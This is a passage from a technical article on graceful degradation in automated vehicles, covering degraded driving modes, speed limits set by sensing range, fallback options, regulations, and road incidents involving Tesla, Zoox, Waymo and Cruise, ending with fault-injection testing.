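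The risk also depends on how often this happens and how long the vehicle stays there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite earlier work that judges a stopping place by these two factors together with the danger of the position. Suppose the shuttle stops in its lane once per 1,000 hours of driving and stands there for half an hour, and that vehicles standing in such places are hit once per 5,000 hours:

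1/1,000 × 0.5 × 1/5,000 = 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour of driving

That is ten times the rate in Mobileye's calculation, which is one critical miss per 100 million hours. Moving the shuttle away within three minutes would reduce it to 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a fast recovery service can improve safety as much as a better sensor.

### From lost capabilities to modes

Engineers can design the levels of degradation in five steps:

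1. List the capabilities the vehicle needs and everything that can take each one away.
2. For each loss, work out what the vehicle can still do safely.
3. Group the results into a small number of modes, with conditions for entering and leaving each.
4. Give each transition a time budget.
5. Prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

The list should contain capabilities such as "detect a person ahead" rather than components such as "front lidar", because mud, fog and a blown fuse can all remove the same capability. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* checks 16 capabilities of an example vehicle, from object detection to fallback functions, against 11 types of fault in six driving conditions. After most faults, such as the failure of one type of sensor or one computer, the vehicle drives on in a degraded mode. After three of the 11 (excessive network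 delay, steering actuator failure and braking actuator failure), it only has to make a controlled stop.

This choice also determines how much hardware the vehicle needs. In the study's model, the vehicle needs at least 70% of its original perception performance to drive on, but only 50% to stop. Under the original policy, the example vehicle met its overall requirements, but in six cases it fell short in particular directions. The worst shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The vehicle passed when the policy was to stop after any camera, lidar or radar failure. Removing individual sensors from the design caused 292 additional shortfalls under the original policy, and 73 when every sensor problem led to a stop.

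All the inputs are invented to demonstrate the method, so the results can't be applied to real cars. The model also leaves out the cost of stopping more often, such as towing and lost service. More frequent stops increase the risk at the roadside, so a manufacturer that chooses "always stop" in order to use one fewer sensor may only replace risk while driving with risk while stopped.

### Matching speed to sight distance

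Reducing speed is the most useful form of degradation because it compensates directly for a shorter view. The shuttle must be able to stop within the distance d at which it reliably detects obstacles:

v × 0.5 + v²/(2 × 4) ≤ d

Solved for the speed, this is the formula that Bansal and colleagues used for their lidar checker, with the shuttle's delay and braking:

v ≤ −2 + √(4 + 8d)

If fog cuts the reliable range to 10 m, the highest speed is −2 + √84 ≈ 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. At a range of 5 m, it is 17 km/h.

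This assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the shuttle may brake at 4 m/s². Both assumptions are doubtful for a town-centre shuttle, because a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s uses up part of the distance and braking at 4 m/s² can throw standing passengers to the floor. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles on fixed routes and in defined areas, limits total horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² if passengers stand or travel without seat belts, unless traffic rules specify otherwise. It allows more in an emergency.

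| Reliable range | Stationary obstacle, braking at 4 m/s² | Stationary obstacle, braking at 2.4 m/s² | Approaching cyclist, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 36 km/h (normal limit) | 31 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h | 27 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 21 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 5 m | 17 km/h | 14 km/h | 5 km/h |

In clear weather, the shuttle usually detects obstacles long before it has to brake hard. In fog, every obstacle first appears at the edge of the shuttle's detection range, so a speed limit based on braking at 4 m/s² would turn ordinary stops into emergency stops. The limit for gentle braking is better when passengers are standing. On streets where cyclists ride toward the shuttle in its path, only the speeds in the last column leave it enough room to stop before they meet.

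*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same idea to cars that keep their lane automatically on motorway-like roads. The manufacturer declares a top speed for the best conditions, and the regulation also defines a "maximum operational speed", which the system must adapt to the weather and the current state of its sensors. The detection range must also allow for the sensors deteriorating over the life of the car.

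The formula requires an accurate value for the range d. This value must apply to the obstacle that is hardest to detect among those the shuttle has to stop for, so a range measured with parked cars is too optimistic for a person lying in the road. The system also has to estimate d while driving, although it cannot observe what it fails to detect. One option is to record how far away the lidar still registers lamp posts that are on the map. A lamp post may reflect more light than a dark coat, so the estimate needs a margin that engineers have measured with realistic clothing.

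### Five modes for the shuttle

The table shows one possible set of modes. The limits are examples, which engineers would have to justify for their own vehicle and route.

| Mode | When it starts | What the shuttle may do | Time budget | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | All capabilities are available and the reliable range is at least 20 m | Drive the whole route at up to 36 km/h | None | When another mode starts |
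| Reduced speed | The range is between 5 and 20 m | Drive the whole route at the speed the range allows | Start slowing within 0.25 s | The range has been above 25 m for 10 s |
| Restricted route | The shuttle loses a capability it needs only in some places, such as recognising traffic lights | Finish the trip on streets that do not need it | Change route before the next such place | The capability passes a test at a scheduled stop |
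| Pulling over | The range is below 5 m, or the shuttle loses a capability it needs everywhere, but it can still find and reach free space | Drive to the nearest suitable space at the speed the range allows, and at most 14 km/h | Stand still within 60 s | Checks confirm that the cause is gone |
| Stopping in lane | The shuttle cannot detect free space or steer to it, or the 60 s have run out | Brake in its lane with hazard lights on | Start braking within 0.25 s | Checks confirm that the cause is gone |

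The shuttle can skip modes. If the steering fails, it goes straight from normal operation to stopping in its lane. If two problems occur together, the stricter of their two modes applies, but engineers have to check whether the combination needs an even stricter one. For example, fog alone calls for reduced speed, and a failed rear sensor alone might only rule out reversing. With both, the shuttle may no longer be able to pull into a space that requires it to reverse.

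The operational design domain must also include the reduced modes. The EU rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre when a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain. If the manufacturer declares that the shuttle operates only with a range of at least 20 m, the shuttle must stop in light fog even if it could safely continue at 26 km/h. Kröger and Brettin mention earlier proposals for such "restricted" domains, such as one where a vehicle drives more slowly in freezing conditions.

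### Time budgets and switching back

The 0.25 s in the table is the shuttle's margin at full speed if the lidar confirmed 20 m of free road just before the lidar lost power. If the lidar sends ten readings a second, the system can wait for two missing readings before declaring a failure, but not for three. With 30 m of confirmed free road, the margin would be 1.25 s.

This budget covers only what was already in the road when the lidar failed. A person who steps out afterwards is not in its last reading, so another channel has to detect them, even if the gap lasts only a quarter of a second.

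A gradual loss of range is easier to handle than a sudden one. If thickening fog shortens the range from 17.5 to 10 m over ten seconds, the shuttle can stay within the limit by slowing at only about 0.3 m/s². The EU rules require vehicles to anticipate leaving their operational design domain, and monitoring the range for a decline is one way to do so.

Pulling over takes longer than stopping in the lane, and the shuttle drives with a known defect during that time. If the nearest free space is 100 m away and the shuttle drives at 4 m/s (14 km/h), it needs 25 s to get there. This may be safer than standing in a traffic lane for half an hour, as long as the remaining sensors can still detect people ahead. If they cannot, driving for another 25 s is more dangerous. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the timing of the manoeuvre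 and the choice of stopping strategy both affect safety after a fault.

To prevent rapid switching, the shuttle enters reduced speed when the estimated range falls below 20 m and leaves it only when the range exceeds 25 m. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor also uses separate limits. If the range alternates between 18 and 22 m in patchy fog, the shuttle slows down once and stays slow. Only the return to a less restricted mode may be delayed in this way. A switch to a stricter mode has to happen within its time budget, even if the shuttle occasionally slows down unnecessarily.

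False reasons for stopping need similar treatment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves. If such a car appears to leave its domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, but then proves to be inside it, the rules do not count this as a reason to stop, and the trip may continue.

A system can also degrade and recover repeatedly without breaking any rule. A loose connector might disable a camera for a few seconds every few minutes, and each recovery would pass its test. Engineers can therefore limit recoveries to, for instance, three an hour, after which the shuttle stays restricted until a technician has examined it.

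### Who or what takes over

When the primary system cannot continue, a human driver, a remote operator or an independent system in the vehicle can take over, or the vehicle can brake.

| Fallback | Time before it can help | Connection | Hardware in the vehicle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | About 10 s | None | Driving controls and a way to alert the driver | The system has to drive safely until the driver is ready |
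| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes | Stable and secure, with little delay | Cameras inside and outside, and an audio link | The connection can fail when the vehicle needs it |
| Independent onboard system | A fraction of a second | None | Its own obstacle detection, computer and power, plus working brakes and steering | Higher cost, and possible common causes of failure |
| Immediate stop | A fraction of a second | None | Brakes and their power supply | Vehicles behind may hit it, and it may stop in a dangerous place |

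**Human driver.** Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver is the fallback but may be doing something else while the system is active. After asking the driver to take over, the system must wait at least 10 s for a response before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At the highest permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in that time. The system may start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, but a single failed sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. A car with one failed sensor must therefore be able to keep driving safely while it waits, so it needs redundant sensors even with a human fallback.

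**Remote operator.** A remote operator can either advise the vehicle, for example by suggesting a path around roadworks, or steer and brake it directly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the connection drops. In its example, an automated car reaches a construction site it cannot handle, and an operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car could hit a worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

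Operators usually choose where to use remote control based on the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection, so they would allow remote operation only where a dedicated system in the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. At the construction site, the car could follow the operator's guidance only if this system could recognise the altered lanes and the workers well enough to stop safely among them. Engineers would then have to prove what the vehicle can do without a connection, which they can test, rather than prove that the connection will hold.

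This would rule out some of the places where remote help is most useful, because a vehicle often needs help where its own perception is weak. However, the dedicated system only has to find a safe way to stop, which is a much smaller task than driving through the site.

Control can also pass between the vehicle and people in stages. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a demonstration by Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025), who work on a monitoring approach called the dependability cage. In the demonstration, the system degraded in a controlled way when automated driving reached its limits, and it transferred responsibility for decisions and control.

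Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, an independent onboard system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. During normal operation, the main driving software continually plans an emergency path to a suitable stopping place and sets a maximum speed for each point along it. If that software fails, a selector switches to Safe Halt, which follows the planned path. Safe Halt uses its own obstacle detection to monitor the corridor ahead and slows the vehicle to avoid a collision.

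Safe Halt can be much simpler than the normal software, like the verified controller in the Simplex architecture, because it does not have to interpret the whole street. But it relies on a path that the normal software planned before it failed. If an earlier perception error led that path onto a pavement, Safe Halt can only brake for people in the corridor. The selector decides by the health of the components, so it would not react if a healthy network missed a pedestrian, and a runtime monitor has to raise that alarm. The selector must keep working whatever else fails, since both the normal path and the emergency path pass through it.

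An **immediate stop** in a straight line needs almost no perception, but it relies on the traffic behind to avoid a collision. Suppose a car follows the shuttle 15 m behind, also at 10 m/s, and its driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 15 + 8.3 = 23.3 m to stop. If the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 12.5 m and the car stops about 4 m behind it. If the shuttle brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 7.1 m and the car hits it at about 14 km/h. A distracted driver who takes 2.5 s to react hits the shuttle at 30 km/h even if it brakes at 4 m/s².

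In earlier work, several members of Brettin's team simulated this situation on an urban road with different braking rates and reaction times. Under their assumptions, a fallback that only brakes in a straight line can be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. The shuttle should stop this way only if it can no longer do anything better.

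### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most designs and rules only cover the time until the vehicle stops, but somebody then has to get it moving again. Kröger and Brettin studied this stage for private cars and collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including broken hardware, a lost radio connection, flash ice, poor road markings and interference by passengers. Some of these problems clear up by themselves and others need a tow truck, so the vehicle should record why it stopped.

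The remote operator has to understand a situation that began without them, often after a long, monotonous wait. They must find out whether the cause is gone and then decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place. They may also have to work out a manoeuvre and check it with the vehicle. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, especially if the data are incomplete or one person supervises several vehicles. Better onboard technology could take over some of this work, but Kröger and Brettin expect outside help to remain indispensable at least while such cars are being introduced.

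If the shuttle stops in a radio dead spot because it has lost contact with its operator, the operator cannot help it leave. Engineers should check reception at the planned stopping places and let the shuttle continue to the next one with coverage if it can still drive safely.

The number of operators also matters, and average workload is a poor guide to how many a fleet needs, because a common cause can stop many vehicles at once. In a fleet of 100 shuttles that each stop once every 20 hours and need ten minutes of help each time, fewer than one operator is busy on average. But if sudden fog stops 30 shuttles together, two operators need two and a half hours to help them all.

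Kröger and Brettin found that EU, German, Swiss and US rules contain no detailed requirements for returning to traffic, and none at all for removing a vehicle whose defect remains. It is also unclear whether a car that has lost one of two power supplies may continue. ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved before the vehicle resumes its trip, whereas under the EU rules the vehicle's own checks can also suffice.

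### What the rules require

The EU regulation is the most relevant one for a driverless shuttle. The vehicle has to detect its own faults and assess whether it can still do the whole driving task. It may continue after a fault that does not significantly affect its performance, but it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after one that prevents it from driving. It should then stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. If the brakes or steering are damaged, the manoeuvre has to allow for their remaining performance. The vehicle must also signal what it is doing, for example with hazard lights.

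The regulation allows the vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. As an exception, an operator on board or, if it is safe, at a remote station may ask a badly positioned vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h with its remaining capabilities. The automated system still drives, because the regulation does not allow a remote operator to. A person standing within 10 m can also move the vehicle with a handheld control if its design provides for this. The amendment of March 2026 added rules for automated parking but left these requirements unchanged.

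UN Regulation No. 157 sets the same target deceleration of at most 4 m/s² for its minimal risk manoeuvre and also allows harder braking after a severe failure. It lists the hard shoulder, the roadside and the car's own lane among the possible stopping areas. It applies only to roads with separated carriageways that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so a town-centre shuttle cannot rely on it.

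In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

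The new UN rules replace the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that do not. If that person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself.

The requirements are mostly general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Engineers can therefore choose a design that suits their vehicle, but the manufacturer has to justify figures such as the shuttle's 5 m minimum range or its 60 s for pulling over, and two manufacturers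 may reach different answers for the same street.

A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would change what happens when a system has too little time left to hand over to its user. The vehicle would have to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition instead of starting the procedure for switching the system off. The proposal is listed under the names of Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council.

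## How degradation has failed on public roads

Since 2023, cars on public roads have failed at every stage of degradation. Some kept driving because their systems did not detect how limited their perception was. Others stopped and waited for help that came late because too many cars needed it at once. After a collision, one car dragged a woman trapped beneath it while pulling over.

### Systems that did not notice they were degraded

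Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes by itself, but a driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The system therefore has to detect when its cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver in time. Tesla developed software for this in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls this software the degradation detection system and counts nine crashes in which it may have failed.

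According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, when it knew of four such crashes, including this one and another that caused an injury. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars.

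In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA names glare and airborne particles as examples. Such a late warning is useless, because the time a driver needs comes on top of the time the software needs. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The first three times in this table are assumptions:

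| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| From the edge of the fog until the software recognises it | 2 s | 50 m |
| From recognition to the alert | 1 s | 25 m |
| From the alert until the driver brakes | 2.5 s | 62.5 m |
| Braking at 7 m/s² | 3.6 s | 44.6 m |
| Total | 9.1 s | 182 m |

If a stationary car is less than 182 m into the fog and FSD does not detect it, a driver who relies on the alert will hit it. If the alert comes one second before impact, the driver will hit the car at full speed.

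Nobody outside Tesla knows the real values of the first two times. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for both. It also asks how long FSD stays on after an alert, whether the car slows down before FSD switches off, how much time passed between the last visibility alert and each crash, and how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. Together, the answers would show whether an alert can ever come early enough, or whether the car has to slow itself down first.

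The letter also says that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver who is watching the road as instructed. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more missed detections.

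Drivers may not have expected to need a warning. The letter quotes a post by Musk claiming that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla about driving in "whiteout conditions", and asks whether such statements are accurate. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle.

The assumption that a camera-based system can reliably detect when its own view is poor seems to have failed. This gives the dispute over camera-only driving a concrete test. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but the title alone is weak evidence because it could refer to almost anything radar once did for the cars.

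A simple plausibility check might have given an earlier sign. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check based on the rule that objects do not vanish would flag a vehicle that disappears from the middle of the lane, whether the cause is fog, dust or low sun. For vehicles that FSD never detected, the system could record the distance at which it first detects other vehicles. If this distance falls from 150 m to 40 m within a minute, the view has probably deteriorated. On an empty road, the system could use lane markings instead.

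Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which it said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Better use of the raw camera signal could plausibly help when the sun overexposes an image, but it is less clear how it would help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Tesla claimed less in its analysis of the nine crashes, where it found that the update to its detection software "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. It did not say that the update would have prevented those three, or suggest that it would have made a difference in the other six.

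In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It was also looking into six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. Neither an answer nor a result of the investigation appears to be public.

A driverless car has nobody on board to warn, so it has to respond to poor visibility by itself. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came upon a fire hidden by heavy smoke. There were no traffic cones around the scene, and the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and the firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

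Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected cars on 8 July and released an update a week later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox wrote, states that the old software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. The report says the update "enhances existing capability", so the cars could already recognise some smoke. The field for the cause of the defect is blank. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* links the recall to an NHTSA directive on how driverless cars behave around emergency crews.

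The car may have depended too much on someone having marked the scene. Cones are a good signal, but in the first minutes of a fire nobody has placed them yet. The smoke was the earlier sign. Unlike thickening fog, a cloud of smoke has an edge, and if the sensors cannot penetrate it, their reliable range is the distance to that edge. A shuttle that matches its speed to this range would slow down as it approached and stop in front of the smoke without having to identify it.

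### Fallbacks that relied on a shared resource

Remote guidance got the Zoox car out of the smoke because only one car needed help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights while hundreds of Waymo cars were on the road.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. If a car's software is uncertain whether it can cross, it requests confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. But the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

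Waymo (2026) gives most of the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
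| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |

The "nearly 1,600" stops in later press reports originally come from the same filing. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that it is not always possible to tell whether a car needed help.

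After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) count of at least 63 retrievals. In its summary, the authority mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it confuses stops with cars, because Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet is about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

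Even a few badly placed cars did serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was a second shared resource, and it was overloaded when the city needed it to deal with the problems caused by the first.

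Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This design relies on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them uncertain at once.

When a queue is overloaded, waits also grow much faster than the number of requests. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but has not said how many were working that evening. Suppose 20 are on duty and each request takes a minute. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so at 18 a minute cars seldom wait long. If the rate rises by 39%, to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 150/20 = 7.5 minutes, long enough to cause a traffic jam.

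The real queue may have been worse, because waiting cars can create more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that an operator may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

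The first warning came when lights began to fail, five hours before the requests became unmanageable. Tracking the number of requests per minute would have shown the overload as it began. Fortune (2025) also reports that before California approved robotaxis as a commercial service in August 2023, city officials had complained about them stopping abruptly.

In response to the December power outage, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests for help at dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as having no power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports Waymo's statement at a March 2026 hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark lights. Waymo is also training its hotline staff and has introduced a system for prioritising problems.

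Removing the request is better than hiring more assistants because it removes the dependence on them. However, it could reduce safety if the assistants had been preventing mistakes. Waymo's explanation does not include how often they told a car not to cross, which is the number needed to judge this. The change also would not help in the next emergency that confuses many cars at once, such as an earthquake that covers streets in debris.

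For those cases, a request for help needs a time limit, just as pulling over does in the shuttle's modes. If no answer comes within 30 s, for example, the car should act by itself, perhaps by turning off before the junction and parking. It has to decide early, because a car already surrounded by traffic may have nowhere to go.

Smith thinks the current definition of a minimal risk condition is too weak because it sets no minimum standard. In his view, a system arguably belongs in SAE level 3 instead of level 4 if it merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over, whereas a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The distinction matters for San Francisco, where each stationary car may have been behaving as designed while the fleet as a whole was blocking the city.

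Waymo's later account describes a backlog, not a lost connection. Several experts had initially told Axios that the power cut had probably disrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants. Even if they were wrong about that day, a car that waits for an assistant's answer would also be stuck if it lost its connection.

Less is known about a similar failure in Wuhan, China, where a "system malfunction" stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget. When that many cars stop together, they must have something in common, which could be a server, a network or a software version, but Engadget does not say which. If the cars lost a central service, a local routine for pulling over could have cleared the road, but a fault in the software on every car could have disabled that routine too.

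### A fallback that caused the injury

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 m) while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, and the reports were published together in January 2024. Koopman (2024) describes the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel as mainly about who knew and said what, and the one by the engineering firm Exponent as a partly redacted analysis of the technical causes.

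Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before those two collided. The other car was one car length ahead in the adjacent lane, Carrier Management (2024) reports. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three of the later errors that led to the dragging: the Cruise car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

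The second error determined which fallback the car chose. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the car classified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor scrape with another vehicle, because it clears the road. But the design assumed that the car could tell a scrape from a collision with a person at the moment when the collision had made its information least reliable.

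The car would need to be very certain that nobody is underneath before pulling over, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, the probability that another vehicle hits a shuttle standing in its lane for half an hour was 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001. Suppose such a collision does as much harm as dragging a person. Pulling over then reduces the expected harm only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Few classifiers are that reliable, especially in the seconds after a crash. Even if standing in the lane were ten times as dangerous, the limit would rise to only 1 in 1,000.

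An empty object list cannot establish that nobody is under a car, because the car's outward-facing sensors generally cannot detect a person there. They usually give the same result whether or not someone is under the car, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the absence of a detection is almost no evidence that the space is clear.

The history of the woman's positions would have been more useful. The car had been tracking her moments before, so it had reason to infer that she was still nearby. After any collision, the software could compare the people it was tracking just beforehand with those it can still detect. If one is missing, the car should stay where it is until a person has checked. This would cause little disruption, because collisions are rare, and it does not require the car to work out which part of it was hit.

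Deciding when a stopped vehicle may move again deserves as much attention as deciding when it should stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* describes another case, in which a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2025 and fell to the ground right beside it. Like the Cruise car, the robotaxi was already in the safest state available, but it then started to move while the person was lying next to it.

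Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the department, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise halted its operations, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

### Why these cases give no success rate

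These failures became public because they blocked a street or hurt someone. Nobody files a report when a car slows down in fog and arrives safely. Calculating how often degradation works requires knowing how many times vehicles needed it, and that number is almost always missing.

Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event like the one in Las Vegas. Its failure rate in heavy smoke is still unknown, because the recall report doesn't give the number of times its cars encountered such smoke. One failure in ten encounters would be a rate of 10%, and one in 10,000 would be 0.01%. Calculating a similar rate for Cruise would require knowing how often its cars pulled over after a collision without harming anyone.

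Tesla's nine crashes are hard to interpret for the same reason, and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the miles driven with FSD in each month, which could be used to calculate a crash rate per mile. Most of those miles were probably in good visibility, so this rate would not show how often the warning works when a driver needs it.

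San Francisco comes closest to providing both numbers. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark traffic lights, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four of the 7,000 crossings. But a two-minute stop on a quiet street counts the same as one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and had at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential.

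Developers could collect the missing data by logging when a difficult condition began, when the vehicle detected it, what the vehicle did and how the episode ended. The vehicle's alarms leave out every degradation it failed to detect, so someone also has to search the recordings for fog, glare and smoke that triggered no alarm.

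## Testing the complete system and arguing that it is safe

Road incidents show how graceful degradation fails, but rarely how often. Developers can measure how often it fails with fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a system's data or components and record how it responds. Because they know when each fault began, they can tell which faults the system failed to detect.

### Fault injection step by step

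1. Choose the faults from the safety analysis. For each one, write down in advance which mode the vehicle should reach and how much time it has.
2. Insert each fault into recorded or simulated sensor data, with a known start, duration and severity.
3. Run the complete system on both the corrupted and the original data.
4. For each fault, note whether the system detected it, how long detection took and which mode followed.
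5. Examine every alarm on the original data, since most of these will be false.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers freeze the lidar 200 times, so that it keeps sending its last good point cloud. The monitor detects 196 of these freezes, 180 of them within the 0.25 s time budget, and the shuttle reaches the right mode in time in 170 cases. The detection rate is 98%, but the whole chain works in only 85% of the tests. The engineers can also use the separate counts to find what to repair. The monitor misses four freezes and detects 16 too late, and in ten cases the shuttle fails to reach the right mode in time despite a timely alarm.

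Recorded data does not change in response to the shuttle's actions. If the system orders an emergency stop, the recording continues as if the shuttle were still driving. Engineers can use it to check which mode the system chose, but they need a simulator or a test track to check whether the shuttle stops in time.

By the rule of three, a fallback has to pass about 150 tests in a row before engineers can claim 98% reliability with 95% confidence. Claiming 99% reliability takes about 300 tests.

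### Faults in cameras, lidars and radars

A published list of faults helps engineers test more than the ones they happen to think of. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues released one together with an open-source toolkit of 94 injection routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They sort faults by their origin:

| Category | Example | Routines | Suggested way to detect it |
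|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser shortens the lidar's range | 26 | Health indicators for each sensor |
| Environmental | Mud on the radar's cover weakens its signal | 34 | Health indicators for each sensor |
| Calibration | Vibration slowly turns a camera | 9 | Consistency checks between sensors |
| Software | A sensor delivers old data | 16 | Checks on timestamps and the order of frames |
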